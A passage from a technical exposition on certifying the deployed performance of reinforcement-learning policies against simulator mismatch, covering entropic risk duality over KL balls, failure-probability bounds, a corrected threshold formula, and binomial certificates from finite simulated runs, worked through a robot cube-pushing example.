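an average over simulated runs only. The risk parameter β can be any number except zero. If β is negative, exp(βR) is largest for the lowest returns, so failures weigh more heavily than in the ordinary mean and J_β lies below it. In the running example the mean is 485.6, while J_β is 476.2 for β = −0.0035 and 422.5 for β = −0.01. As β approaches zero, J_β approaches the mean. As β falls without limit, J_β approaches the lowest return the simulator can produce, here 100.

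The negative of J_β, which measures cost, is called the entropic risk measure. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) cites Föllmer and Schied's textbook *Stochastic Finance* for the name.

### The duality and its proof

For negative β, the exponential criterion solves a minimisation problem over all trajectory distributions:

J_β = min over ρ̂ of { E_ρ̂[R] + D(ρ̂, ρ)/|β| }.

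J_β is the lowest total an adversary can reach by choosing the deployment distribution, where the total is the mean return plus a penalty of 1/|β| points for every nat of divergence from the simulator. Each nat adds 100 points at β = −0.01 and 286 at β = −0.0035. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) attributes the formula to Donsker and Varadhan (1975). The formula requires E_ρ[exp(βR)] to be finite, which always holds when returns are bounded.

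The proof takes a few lines. Reweight the simulated trajectories by exp(βR) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

ρ_β(τ) = ρ(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / E_ρ[exp(βR)].

The logarithm of ρ_β/ρ is then βR − βJ_β. For any ρ̂ with finite divergence from ρ, split log(ρ̂/ρ) into log(ρ̂/ρ_β) + log(ρ_β/ρ) and average over ρ̂:

D(ρ̂, ρ) = D(ρ̂, ρ_β) + β E_ρ̂[R] − β J_β.

Dividing by β, which is negative, and rearranging gives

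E_ρ̂[R] = J_β − D(ρ̂, ρ)/|β| + D(ρ̂, ρ_β)/|β|.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ̂ equals ρ_β. Moving the middle term to the left therefore proves the duality, and shows that the adversary's best choice is ρ_β. If ρ̂ lies in the KL ball, D(ρ̂, ρ) is at most ε, so

E_ρ̂[R] ≥ J_β − ε/|β|.

Noorani and colleagues use this bound. They state their result for a policy that maximises J_β, but the proof never uses that property. The bound holds for any policy and every negative β. After training, an engineer can therefore choose whichever β gives the best certificate, even if the training used a different β or none.

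The bound compares a risk-averse score in simulation with an ordinary mean in deployment, so it does not give a lower limit on the deployed value of J_β. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) notes that the duality does not seem useful for finding such a limit, and instead derives bounds from Rényi divergence, which is related to KL divergence.

### Choosing β for a certificate

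The table lists values of the bound for the running example at ε = 0.05. Its last column gives the divergence between the reweighted distribution ρ_β and the simulated one.

| β | J_β | ε/\|β\| | Certified mean | D(ρ_β, ρ) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 483.6 | 50.0 | 433.6 | 0.002 |
| −0.002 | 481.2 | 25.0 | 456.2 | 0.011 |
| −0.0035 | 476.2 | 14.3 | 461.9 | 0.048 |
| −0.005 | 469.1 | 10.0 | 459.1 | 0.140 |
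| −0.01 | 422.5 | 5.0 | 417.5 | 1.304 |

The deduction ε/|β| is large when β is close to zero. Making β more negative shrinks the deduction but also lowers J_β. At β = −0.01, more than half of the runs under the adversary's preferred distribution fail. That distribution is 1.3 nats from the simulator, 26 times the permitted radius, so a certificate with this β guards against environments far outside the ball.

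The bound is tightest when ρ_β lies on the ball's surface. The divergence D(ρ_β, ρ) grows continuously from zero as β decreases from zero, so for moderate ε some β makes it equal to ε. When ρ̂ equals this ρ_β, the last term in the identity is zero and the mean return equals J_β − ε/|β|. The bound is therefore the lowest mean return in the ball.

In the example this happens at β = −0.00354, where the lowest mean return is 461.9. Under this distribution, the share of 500-point runs falls from 90% to 82.7%, while 420-point runs rise from 8% to 9.8% and failures from 2% to 7.6%. Each trajectory's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its return, so trajectories with the same return keep their relative frequencies.

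The exception is a ball large enough to contain the distribution in which every run fails, which is log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats, from the simulator. If ε is at least that large, the lowest expected return is 100, and the bound approaches 100 only as β falls without limit.

Finding the best β is easy in practice. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet, 2019) proves that the optimisation is convex in 1/|β|, so a standard numerical search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the global one. β also does not have to be exact, since any value between −0.003 and −0.004 certifies an expected return of at least 461.3 in the example.

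For a fixed β, the certified mean falls along a straight line as ε grows, by 1/|β| points per nat. This line touches the curve of true worst means at one radius and lies below it everywhere else. The line for β = −0.01 touches the curve at ε = 1.3, so −0.01 is the right choice for that radius. Getting the tightest certificates at several radii therefore requires optimising β separately for each.

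Birrell and colleagues also show that the bound remains valid if D counts only the information that determines the return. This applies to the trailing cable from the previous section, and it keeps the bound useful when episodes have no time limit. If the return no longer changes once the cube reaches its target, D need only include the steps up to then.

### How the loss grows with a small radius

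For β near zero, Noorani and colleagues expand the exponential criterion as

J_β ≈ E_ρ[R] − (|β|/2) Var(R),

with the mean and variance taken in simulation. The certified loss, compared with the simulated mean, is then about (|β|/2) Var(R) + ε/|β|. It is smallest at |β| = √(2ε/Var(R)), where the two terms are equal and add up to

√(2ε · Var(R)).

*Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2015) proves this expansion and the one for the best β. In the running example, the variance is 3,505, so the standard deviation is 59.2 points. At ε = 0.05, the loss is 18.7 points and the lowest expected return is 466.9.

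That is 5 points above the true worst mean of 461.9, so 466.9 is an estimate and not a certificate. The approximation is too optimistic because the returns are lopsided, with a few runs far below the mean. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derives the next term. For the minimum it is

ε κ₃ / (3 Var(R)),

where κ₃ is the average cube of the return's deviation from its mean. Rare, severe failures make κ₃ strongly negative. Here the term takes off another 5.5 points, which brings the estimate to 461.3, slightly below the exact value.

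The approximate β still gives a valid certificate, because the exact bound holds for every negative β. The formula gives β = −0.0053, for which J_β − ε/|β| is 457.7. This bound is 4 points lower than necessary, but it requires no search.

Because of the square root, even a small ball permits a noticeable loss. Reducing ε a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, reduces the worst loss only from 23.7 points to about 1.9. In the Gaussian example, however, the divergence grew with the square of the error in the cube's position, so halving that error divides ε by four and roughly halves the loss. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds the same square root for a whole family of smooth divergences.

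The exponential criterion gives a tighter bound here than Pinsker's inequality, which Dupuis and colleagues use for comparison. Pinsker's inequality limits the loss in expected return to half the range of returns times √(2ε). The simulated returns run from 100 to 500, so at ε = 0.05 the loss is at most 63.2 points and the certified mean is 422.4. The exponential criterion certifies a mean of 461.9 because it reflects the variance of the returns, and most runs score close to the mean.

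### An environment that produces the worst case

The bound is exact over the ball, but the ball may contain distributions that no environment can produce with the given policy. If ρ_β is one of them, the lowest mean that can occur is higher than the certified value. Whether this happens depends on the source of randomness in the simulated runs.

Suppose first that the policy is deterministic and every episode starts in the same state s₀. All the randomness then comes from the transitions, and it is possible to construct transition probabilities that turn ρ into ρ_β. Let the episode have T steps, write a for the action π takes in state s, and define

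h_t(s) = E_ρ[ exp(β × rewards from step t onward) | s_t = s ],

with each reward discounted as in R and h_T = 1. A low value of h means that simulated runs from that state usually go well. The function satisfies

h_t(s) = exp(β γ^t r(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) h_{t+1}(s′),

with the sum over next states s′, so it can be computed backward from the last step. Now let the transition probabilities at step t be

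P̂_t(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) h_{t+1}(s′) / Σ P(x | s, a) h_{t+1}(x),

with the sum over all next states x. These favour next states from which the simulated policy tends to do badly.

To check the result, multiply P̂_t along a trajectory. By the equation for h_t, the denominator at step t equals h_t(s_t) exp(−β γ^t r(s_t, a_t)). Each step therefore multiplies the simulated transition probability by

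exp(β γ^t r(s_t, a_t)) · h_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) / h_t(s_t).

The exponentials combine into exp(βR). All the h's cancel except h_T, which is 1, and h_0(s₀), which is E_ρ[exp(βR)], so the product is ρ_β(τ), as required. If all the randomness in the running example comes from transitions, some environment lowers the mean to 461.9.

If the start state is random, multiplying p₀(s) by h_0(s) and rescaling gives the initial-state distribution that ρ_β needs. If only the transitions can change, perhaps because a fixture places the cube the same way in both settings, the certificate may be lower than the true lowest expected return.

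### Transitions that change from step to step

The construction uses different transition probabilities at different steps. To see why, suppose a deterministic policy pushes the cube and, if that fails, pushes it once more from the same position. Each push fails 10% of the time in simulation, so both fail in 1% of episodes. The return is 500 if either push works and 100 if both fail, so the mean is 496.

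At β = −0.00347, a failed episode gets four times the weight of a successful one. In the worst environment, the first push then fails 12.6% of the time and the second 30.8%. The same increase in failure probability does more damage at the second push, because the episode fails if that push fails, whereas a failure on the first push leaves another chance. Episodes fail 3.9% of the time, the expected return is 484.5, and the divergence is 0.024 nats.

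Noorani and colleagues' perturbed MDP has a single P̂ for all steps, so if the state records only the cube's position, both pushes must fail with the same probability. An environment with the same divergence of 0.024 nats can raise that probability to 16.6%, which makes 2.8% of episodes fail and lowers the mean to 488.9. The certificate of 484.5 is still correct, but 4.4 points lower than necessary. Including the step number in the state removes the gap mathematically, because the two pushes then start from different states. Including it makes sense only if the physical system's transition probabilities can change during an episode, as when a motor warms up.

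*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* reaches a similar conclusion for Markov chains. No single transition matrix attains the bound over a finite number of steps, but one does for the long-run average cost per step, because the number of steps remaining no longer matters.

Lam studies a related restriction, in which the randomness comes from a series of independent draws, such as the service times in a queue, and every draw must follow the same changed distribution. The loss still grows with the square root of the divergence, but it now depends on the variance of a function g(x) instead of the variance of the outcome, where g(x) is the sum over all steps of the expected outcome when that step's draw equals x. For a given total divergence, this loss is never larger to first order than the loss when every step can change separately. The two losses are equal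 to first order if the outcome is a sum of the same function of each draw, but they differ in cases like the two pushes, where the effect of one draw depends on another.

### Random policies

ρ_β gives more weight to trajectories with low returns, whatever caused them, including unlucky actions sampled from the policy. If the policy is stochastic, ρ_β therefore generally requires different action probabilities as well as different transition probabilities, and changing the environment cannot change the policy's action probabilities.

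As an extreme case, suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 500 and one that always returns 100, for a mean of 300. The environment adds no randomness, so any change in its transitions makes the divergence infinite, and the mean stays at 300 in every environment inside the ball. But at ε = 0.05 the bound certifies a mean of only 237, because it also covers a distribution that picks the bad action 65.7% of the time.

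Noorani, Baras and Johansson (2023) consider random policies in *Risk-Sensitive RL Using Sampling-Based Expectation-Maximization*, so the bound is valid in their setting but usually not exact. They use the same weights exp(βR), but they hold the transitions fixed and change the action probabilities to fit the reweighted trajectories, which gives a training method. The same ρ_β can thus describe a changed environment, a changed policy or a mixture of the two, and a certificate has to allow for all of them unless it separates the randomness of the transitions from that of the policy.

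Such a certificate is possible if the transition probabilities in the simulator are known. *InFlow* (2026), which plans seasonal energy storage, applies the duality to the transition distribution inside a step-by-step calculation instead of to whole trajectories. The same idea works here. Set V_T = 0 and calculate backward:

V_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ γ^t r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(β V_{t+1}(s′)) ].

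The exponential average covers the next states, which the environment determines, while the ordinary average covers the policy's actions. Applying the duality at each step and adding up the divergences with the chain rule gives

E_ρ̂[R] ≥ E[V_0(s₀)] − ε/|β|

for every environment in the ball that has the same initial-state distribution. This is never lower than J_β − ε/|β|, since an exponential average with negative β never exceeds an ordinary one. It gives the correct limit of 300 in the coin-toss example, when β falls without limit. With the best β it is exact for environments whose transitions can vary from step to step.

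The drawback is that calculating V_t requires an average over next states for every state, action and step, which is feasible for small problems but rarely for a robot arm with continuous joint positions. J_β needs only a list of simulated returns. The engineer could also deploy a deterministic version of the policy that always takes the most probable action, but this is a different policy, so its returns would have to be simulated separately.

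## A lower bound on the probability of good performance

In the running example, the mean return is at least 461.9 points in every deployment within 0.05 nats of the simulator. The definition of robustness instead requires a limit on how many runs return ξ or less. Noorani and colleagues derive such a limit from the mean in one step, but the result is loose. A bound that starts from the simulated failure rate gives a much smaller δ.

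### From the mean to the failure probability

Call R_max − R the shortfall of a run. A failed run, one with a return of ξ or less, has a shortfall of at least R_max − ξ. No run has a negative shortfall, so the mean shortfall is at least the failure probability times R_max − ξ. Rearranging gives the reverse Markov inequality,

Pr[R ≤ ξ] ≤ (R_max − E[R]) / (R_max − ξ),

for any ξ below R_max. Noorani and colleagues apply it to the deployment distribution ρ̂. They don't know the deployed mean, but by the duality it is at least J_β − ε/|β|, and substituting this lower bound can only increase the right-hand side. The result is the part of their Theorem 2 that covers negative β:

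Pr[R ≤ ξ] ≤ (R_max − J_β + ε/|β|) / (R_max − ξ) for τ drawn from ρ̂.

By their Corollary 3.1, the policy is (ξ, δ, ε)-robust with δ equal to the right-hand side. Calculating this δ requires no deployment data, since J_β comes from the simulator and the designer chooses ξ, ε and β.

With the best β for ε = 0.05, the example gives δ = (500 − 461.9)/(500 − 400) = 0.381, so at least 61.9% of runs return more than 400 points in every environment in the ball. When the certified mean falls to ξ, δ reaches 1 and the lower bound on the probability is 0. For ξ = 400, this happens at a radius of about 0.39 nats.

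δ also depends on R_max. If a designer knew only that returns cannot exceed 1,000, the same certified mean would give δ = 538.1/600, or 0.90. The designer can safely set R_max to the highest return that the simulator can produce, because no deployment at a finite divergence can produce a higher one.

Theorem 2 also has a part for positive β, which limits the probability of high returns:

Pr[R ≥ ξ] ≤ (J_β + ε/β) / ξ.

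This part of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality, which needs nonnegative returns and a positive ξ. The theorem states neither condition. This part has no bearing on robustness, which requires low returns to be rare.

### A misprint in the formula for the threshold

A designer may prefer to fix δ and ask which threshold the policy can guarantee. Solving the corollary for ξ gives

ξ = R_max − (R_max − J_β + ε/|β|) / δ.

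The paper prints a different formula, both in the preprint and in Noorani and colleagues' journal version:

ξ = R_max − (R_max/δ) (1 − J_β + ε/(βR_max)).

The printed formula omits the division of J_β by R_max and the absolute value around β. In the running example, J_β is 476.2 for β = −0.0035. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, the correct threshold is 423.8 points, but the printed formula gives about 475,700, which exceeds the task's maximum of 500.

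That number is clearly implausible, but correcting only the division gives 481, which looks plausible and is still wrong. Because β is negative and the formula doesn't take its absolute value, ε enters with the wrong sign, so a larger radius would raise the guaranteed threshold. The errors affect only this formula. The theorem and the expression for δ are correct.

### Policies that do not maximise the exponential criterion

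Noorani and colleagues state the theorem for a policy that maximises J_β. It holds for every policy, with J_β evaluated for that policy, because the bound on the mean and the reverse Markov inequality both hold for every policy.

For fixed β, ξ, ε and R_max, maximising J_β minimises the δ given by the formula.

Almost any policy with a varying return has informative triples (ξ, δ, ε), whether or not it is optimal. This bears on the paper's remark that such triples cannot be found in general, although they can for optimal policies. If a policy's simulated mean return is higher than its lowest simulated return, ξ can be set between the two. For a small enough ε, some β then keeps J_β − ε/|β| above ξ, so δ is below 1. The policy sometimes fails to exceed ξ in simulation, so the guarantee does not merely restate that very low returns are impossible.

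An optimal policy can also have an uninformative δ. If a task is so hard that the best policy averages 300 points, the formula gives a δ above 1 at ξ = 400, even with ε close to zero. The remark would be correct as a warning that some choices of ξ and ε give no useful δ, or that nothing useful follows without information about the simulated returns. But in those cases the usefulness of δ depends on the policy's performance in simulation and the size of the ball, not on how the policy was trained.

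### A bound from the simulated failure rate

Let p be the probability that a simulated run returns more than ξ, and q the same probability in deployment. If we keep only the verdict on each run, good or failed, the divergence between deployment and simulation is

kl(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The verdict is one part of the information in a trajectory, so the chain rule splits the total divergence into a term for the verdict and a term for everything else:

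D(ρ̂, ρ) = kl(q, p) + q D(ρ̂_good, ρ_good) + (1 − q) D(ρ̂_fail, ρ_fail).

Here ρ_good and ρ_fail are the distributions of simulated trajectories among good and failed runs, and hats mark the corresponding distributions in deployment. The formula follows from writing the probability of a good trajectory as qρ̂_good in deployment and pρ_good in simulation. The logarithm of their ratio is log(q/p) plus log(ρ̂_good/ρ_good), and the log ratio for failed trajectories splits in the same way.

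The last two terms are never negative, so every deployment in the ball satisfies

kl(q, p) ≤ ε.

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the usual name for the earlier result that discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence.

As q falls from p to 0, kl(q, p) rises steadily from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)). If ε is below that limit, exactly one q below p satisfies kl(q, p) = ε. The probability of good performance in deployment cannot be lower than this q, so the policy is (ξ, 1 − q, ε)-robust. If ε reaches the limit, the lower bound is 0, which does not rule out failure on every run.

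The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but bisection finds q quickly. In the running example, p is 0.98. For ε = 0.05, q = 0.93 is too high because its divergence is only 0.039 nats, and q = 0.92 is too low because its divergence is 0.053 nats. Further bisection gives q = 0.922, so at most 7.8% of runs fail. This confirms the earlier claim that the policy is (400, 0.1, 0.05)-robust. The reverse Markov inequality is too weak to confirm it, since it only limits failures to 38% of runs.

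This bound gives a δ below 1 for any policy that sometimes exceeds ξ in simulation, if the KL ball is small enough. For example, a policy that fails in half of its simulated runs fails in at most 65.7% of deployed runs at ε = 0.05.

### No smaller δ holds for the whole ball

The chain rule also shows that the bound is exact. For the q that solves kl(q, p) = ε, multiplying the probability of every good simulated trajectory by q/p and that of every failed one by (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives a distribution in which good trajectories have total probability q and failed ones 1 − q. This rescaling leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the last two terms of the chain rule are zero and the divergence is exactly ε. The new distribution is therefore in the ball, and no δ smaller than 1 − q is valid for every member.

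If every simulated run is good, p is 1 and the formula divides by zero. In that case, no run can fail in any deployment in the ball.

In the example, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of a 100-point run by 3.9 and that of every other run by 0.94. The distribution with the lowest mean is slightly different, with 7.6% of runs failing instead of 7.8%.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, prove the same result for a broad class of divergences that includes KL. They want a prediction model to report a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, even when future data differ from the data used to test the model. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, apply the method to trajectories from a simulator and a real robot. They use a score for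 how well a trajectory satisfies a formal specification, such as a speed limit near a person, instead of the return that Noorani and colleagues use.

An earlier derivation in operations research starts from the duality. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply it to a quantity that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In terms of good runs, this amounts to replacing the return by a reward of 1 if R exceeds ξ and 0 if it doesn't. The deployed mean of that reward is q, so the bound on the mean becomes

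q ≥ −(1/λ) log(1 − p + p exp(−λ)) − ε/λ

for every positive λ, where λ plays the part of |β|. The best λ in the example is 1.42, and it gives 0.922 again. So the duality itself loses nothing here. The loss comes from applying it to the return and converting the result to a probability afterwards.

### When an environment can reach the bound

As with the lowest mean, the distribution that attains the bound may be one that no environment can produce. The previous section's construction of an environment that attains the lowest mean relies on exp(βR) being a product with one factor for each step. The indicator of a good run is not such a product, because the effect of a transition on it depends on the points already earned. For example, the next transition may decide whether a run with 300 points fails, but a run with 450 points is already good if rewards are never negative.

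An environment that attains the highest failure rate must therefore generally make its transition probabilities depend on both the step and the points already earned. The same backward calculation works if the state includes both, the policy is deterministic, and the initial-state distribution can change, but it starts from the weights q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) at the end of the episode instead of from 1. In the definition, however, P̂ depends only on the state and action, so if the state leaves out the running total or the step number, the true worst failure rate can be lower than the certificate.

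For the policy that gets two attempts at a push, the certificate at a radius of 0.024 nats is 3.9%, but only 2.8% of episodes fail if both pushes must have the same failure probability. The certificate can also be too high for random policies, because it allows for changes in their action probabilities, as the bound on the mean did.

### The two bounds compared

The table gives both failure limits for the running example with ξ = 400. The reverse Markov column uses the lowest mean in the ball, which corresponds to the best β for each radius.

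| ε | Lowest mean in the ball | Failure limit from reverse Markov | Failure limit from kl(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485.6 | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 476.2 | 23.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 461.9 | 38.1% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 449.5 | 50.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 323.9 | none | 42.7% |

The first row has no deployment error, so the only loss in the bound comes from the reverse Markov inequality. The mean shortfall is 14.4 points. Of these, 6.4 come from the 420-point runs, which are not failures, and 8 come from failures that each lose 400 points. The inequality uses only the total, so it has to allow for all 14.4 points coming from runs that return exactly 400 and lose 100 points each, in which case 14.4% of runs would fail.

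At a radius of 1 nat, the reverse Markov inequality gives no guarantee, while the other bound still guarantees that at least 57% of runs are good. Its upper limit on the failure rate reaches 100% only at 3.9 nats. A low failure rate is nevertheless sensitive to small changes, since a divergence of only 0.008 nats can double it from 2% to 4%.

The two bounds are nearly equal when failed runs score just below the threshold. Suppose a second policy returns 500 points in 90% of simulated runs and 395 in the other 10%. At ε = 0.05, its lowest possible mean return is 478.3, so the failure probability is at most 21.7% by the reverse Markov inequality. The bound from kl(q, p) is 20.7%.

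The second policy fails five times as often as the first in simulation, and its exact limit is 21%, compared with 8% for the first. The reverse Markov inequality would rank the policies the other way, with a limit of 22% for the second and 38% for the first. The second policy's failures are milder, so it may still be the better choice for other reasons, but not if the requirement is to exceed 400 points as often as possible.

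The guaranteed thresholds differ even more. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the corrected formula guarantees that 90% of runs return more than 119 points. Cauchois and colleagues prove that the exact threshold for a given δ is a quantile of the simulated distribution, at a level that depends only on δ and ε. For these values, up to 3.1% of simulated runs may fail to exceed the threshold. Only 2% return less than 420, so the 90% guarantee holds for every threshold below 420.

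### Requirements for very low failure rates

Read in reverse, the exact bound tells a designer how rarely a policy must fail in simulation to meet a requirement in deployment. Operations researchers have studied this problem under the name of chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. Hu and Hong show that requiring δ throughout a KL ball is equivalent to requiring a lower failure rate in the original model. That lower rate is the largest value, over all positive t, of

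(exp(−ε)(1 + t)^δ − 1) / t.

They note that *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) reached a similar result by a different method. The table gives the simulated failure rates permitted for two radii.

| Failure rate required in deployment | Permitted in simulation, ε = 0.01 | Permitted in simulation, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.81% |
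| 1% | 0.16% | 0.0025% |

At ε = 0.05, tightening the limit on the deployed failure rate from 10% to 1% reduces the permitted simulated failure rate by a factor of more than 1,000. A rare event can become many times more frequent with only a small increase in KL divergence, because the divergence weights each logarithm by the deployed probability, which is still small.

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) show the effect on a set of 25 normal distributions in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*. They choose the central distribution that minimizes the radius of a KL ball containing all 25, and find a radius of 0.19. For a required failure rate of 1%, they report a permitted rate of zero. Hu and Hong prove that the permitted rate is positive for every radius, and their formula gives about 2 in 100 billion here. The difference doesn't matter in practice,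 because no designer could confirm a rate that low by simulation.

Heinlein and colleagues recommend limiting the ratio of the two probability distributions instead. If no event is more than M times as likely in deployment as in simulation, the failure rate can rise at most M-fold, so a failure rate of up to 1%/M in simulation guarantees at most 1% in deployment. For the 25 normal distributions, M = 2.05 is enough, so the failure rate in simulation can be as high as 0.49%.

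This limit is much harder to justify for trajectories, because the ratios multiply over the steps. If a push fails 10% of the time in simulation and 30% in reality, each failed push contributes a factor of 3, and five in a row contribute a factor of 243. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in both but a different mean, no finite M bounds the ratio even for one step.

Another option is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Zhao and colleagues give the formula for this case, in which the failure rate can rise by at most ε. For a distance of 0.05, a simulated failure rate of 2% can rise to at most 7% in deployment. But if ε is at least δ, this distance can't be used to certify the requirement, because a policy that never fails in simulation could still fail at a rate of ε when deployed.

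### Comparing policies with the exact bound

For a fixed radius, the worst-case failure rate increases with the failure rate in simulation. Hu and Hong conclude that the decision that minimises the failure probability in the original model also minimises the worst-case failure probability, so the robust problem needs no separate optimisation. In their setting, the decision does not affect the distribution of the random quantities. Because a policy does affect the distribution of trajectories, their conclusion applies to policies only if the same radius suits every policy.

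Choosing the policy with the lower simulated failure rate may mean choosing the one with the weaker guarantee. Suppose that, of the two policies that push the cube's corners at different rates, the one with a divergence of 1.54 nats fails in 1% of simulated runs and the one with a divergence of 0.015 nats fails in 3%. Given those divergences, the first can fail in up to 48% of deployed runs and the second in up to 6.4%.

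### What the exponential criterion still offers

The exact bound is the better certificate for a finished policy, but maximising p directly is a difficult way to train one. Jiang and Guan list two general obstacles to working with such probabilities. The set of decisions that satisfy a chance constraint is usually not convex, so an optimiser can get stuck, and calculating the probability may require an integral over many dimensions. A simulator can replace the integral with sampled runs, but classifying each run as good or bad still provides very little information, because the classification changes abruptly at ξ and is constant on either side.

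Early in training, for example, every run might return between 100 and 300 points. All of these runs are failures at ξ = 400, so the learning algorithm cannot rank them by success or failure alone. The exponential criterion distinguishes them because exp(βR) varies smoothly with the return. At β = −0.0035, it is 0.70 for a return of 100 and 0.35 for a return of 300. Training on J_β can therefore improve a policy long before its first success.

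The two goals are related but not the same. Noorani and colleagues cite a theorem that, for very long trajectories, maximising J_β with a negative β makes the probability of a return below some constant ψ shrink as fast as possible. The theorem establishes only that a suitable ψ exists, and the designer cannot set it to the required threshold. In short episodes, J_β may well favour a policy that fails more often. For example, at β = −0.0035, the policy that returns 395 points in 10% of its runs has a J_β of 487.6, compared with 476.2 for the policy in the running example.

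Hu and Hong show that if the mean return stays above ξ throughout a KL ball of radius ε, the simulated failure probability is below exp(−ε). To see why, let f be the simulated failure probability and consider the distribution of failed runs alone. Its mean return is at most ξ, so it must lie outside the ball, and its divergence from simulation, log(1/f), must exceed ε. A 5% limit on the failure probability corresponds to a radius of 3.0 nats.

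Hu and Hong show that this condition is the same as the Bernstein approximation, Nemirovski and Shapiro's convex substitute for a chance constraint. Any policy that meets the condition also meets the chance constraint, but the condition can be very strict. The policy in the running example fails in only 2% of simulated runs, but its lowest mean drops to 400 at 0.39 nats, so it would not pass the test for a 5% limit.

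A designer can avoid this strictness by using J_β only for training, then calculating the certificate from kl(q, p). This calculation requires the value of p. The running example assumes a value, but for a trained neural network, the designer has to estimate p from simulated runs.

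## Certificates from a finite number of simulated runs

Suppose a designer simulates the policy in the running example 1,000 times and counts 20 failures. A policy that fails 1.5% or 2.5% of the time could easily produce the same count, so a certificate has to allow for sampling error as well as the difference between simulation and deployment.

### The binomial certificate

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a simulator as a random number generator that produces one result per run. If the runs are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, however complicated the robot or its contacts. A classical limit for binomial counts, due to Clopper and Pearson, then bounds the simulated failure rate. Adding the exact bound for the KL ball from the previous section gives this procedure:

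1. Fix the policy, the threshold ξ, the radius ε and the number of runs n.
2. Run n independent simulations and count the runs k that return ξ or less.
3. Find the upper limit u, the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n runs would still have a probability of at least 5%.
4. Find δ, the largest deployed failure rate for which kl(1 − δ, 1 − u) ≤ ε.

The policy is then (ξ, δ, ε)-robust with 95% confidence. For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, u is 2.9%. If the true rate were 3%, only about 3% of batches of 1,000 runs would contain 20 or fewer failures. With ε = 0.05, step 4 raises the limit to 9.6%, compared with 7.8% when the simulated rate is known to be 2%.

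Let f be the true failure rate in simulation. Step 3 works because the limit u falls below f only when the count is so low that, at rate f, a count that low or lower has a probability under 5%. Such counts occur in fewer than 5% of batches. Step 4 doesn't reduce the confidence level further, because if u is at least f, the resulting δ is valid for every deployment in the ball at once.

The textbook normal approximation would give 2.7% instead of 2.9%, and it would give zero if no run failed. Vincent and colleagues list several common intervals that do not guarantee their stated confidence, and note that no method without added randomness can improve on the Clopper–Pearson limit. For 1,000 runs without a failure, that limit is still 0.30%, because those runs don't rule out failures in the simulator. With ε = 0.05, it rises to 3.3%.

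Someone who keeps simulating until the count looks good, or picks ξ after seeing the returns, will get a limit that is too low more than 5% of the time. A designer who wants a limit for every threshold at once can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, on which Vincent and colleagues base some of their other bounds. This adds √(log(1/0.05)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate at every threshold. With 1,000 runs, the addition is 3.9 percentage points, so the limit for ξ = 400 becomes 5.9%, and the certificate at ε = 0.05 becomes 14.6%.

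Bounding the mean return requires an assumption about how bad a run can be, because a very rare run with an enormous loss could lower the mean without appearing in the sample. Bounding the failure rate requires no such assumption. Vincent and colleagues therefore assume a known maximum loss when they bound the mean. In the running example, if returns cannot be negative, their method gives 95% confidence that the mean return in simulation is above 466 points, which is 19 points below the observed mean. This bound does not yet account for differences between simulation and deployment.

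### More simulation does not reduce the shift

The table applies the procedure to batches of different sizes in which 2% of the runs failed.

| Simulated runs | Failures | 95% limit in simulation | Certificate at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.1% | 8.0% |

More runs bring the limit in simulation close to 2%, but the certificate cannot fall below 7.8%. The remaining 5.8 points come from the radius, which simulated runs give no information about. The 95% confidence describes how often the procedure gives a valid limit when the deployment lies in the ball, not the probability that the deployment lies there.

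Certifying a low failure rate takes a very large number of simulated runs. At ε = 0.05, 95 runs without a failure are enough to certify a deployed failure rate of at most 10%. Certifying a rate of at most 1% takes about 120,000 runs without a failure, because the simulated failure rate has to be below 0.0025%.

If a designer ignores the shift, running more simulations can make the stated confidence less accurate. Suppose the policy fails in 2% of simulated runs and 3% of deployed ones. By a formula that Vincent and colleagues derive, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 100 simulated runs covers the deployed rate 87% of the time. That falls to 44% with 1,000 runs and almost zero with 10,000. The limit from 100 runs usually covers the deployed rate only because it includes a large allowance for sampling error. With more runs, that allowance shrinks and the limit approaches the simulated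 rate of 2%.

### A shift in the distribution of costs

To allow for such differences, Vincent and colleagues don't use KL divergence. They compare the distributions of total cost, which corresponds to the negative of the return, by the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

sup over x of [ F_sim(x) − F_true(x) ] ≤ α,

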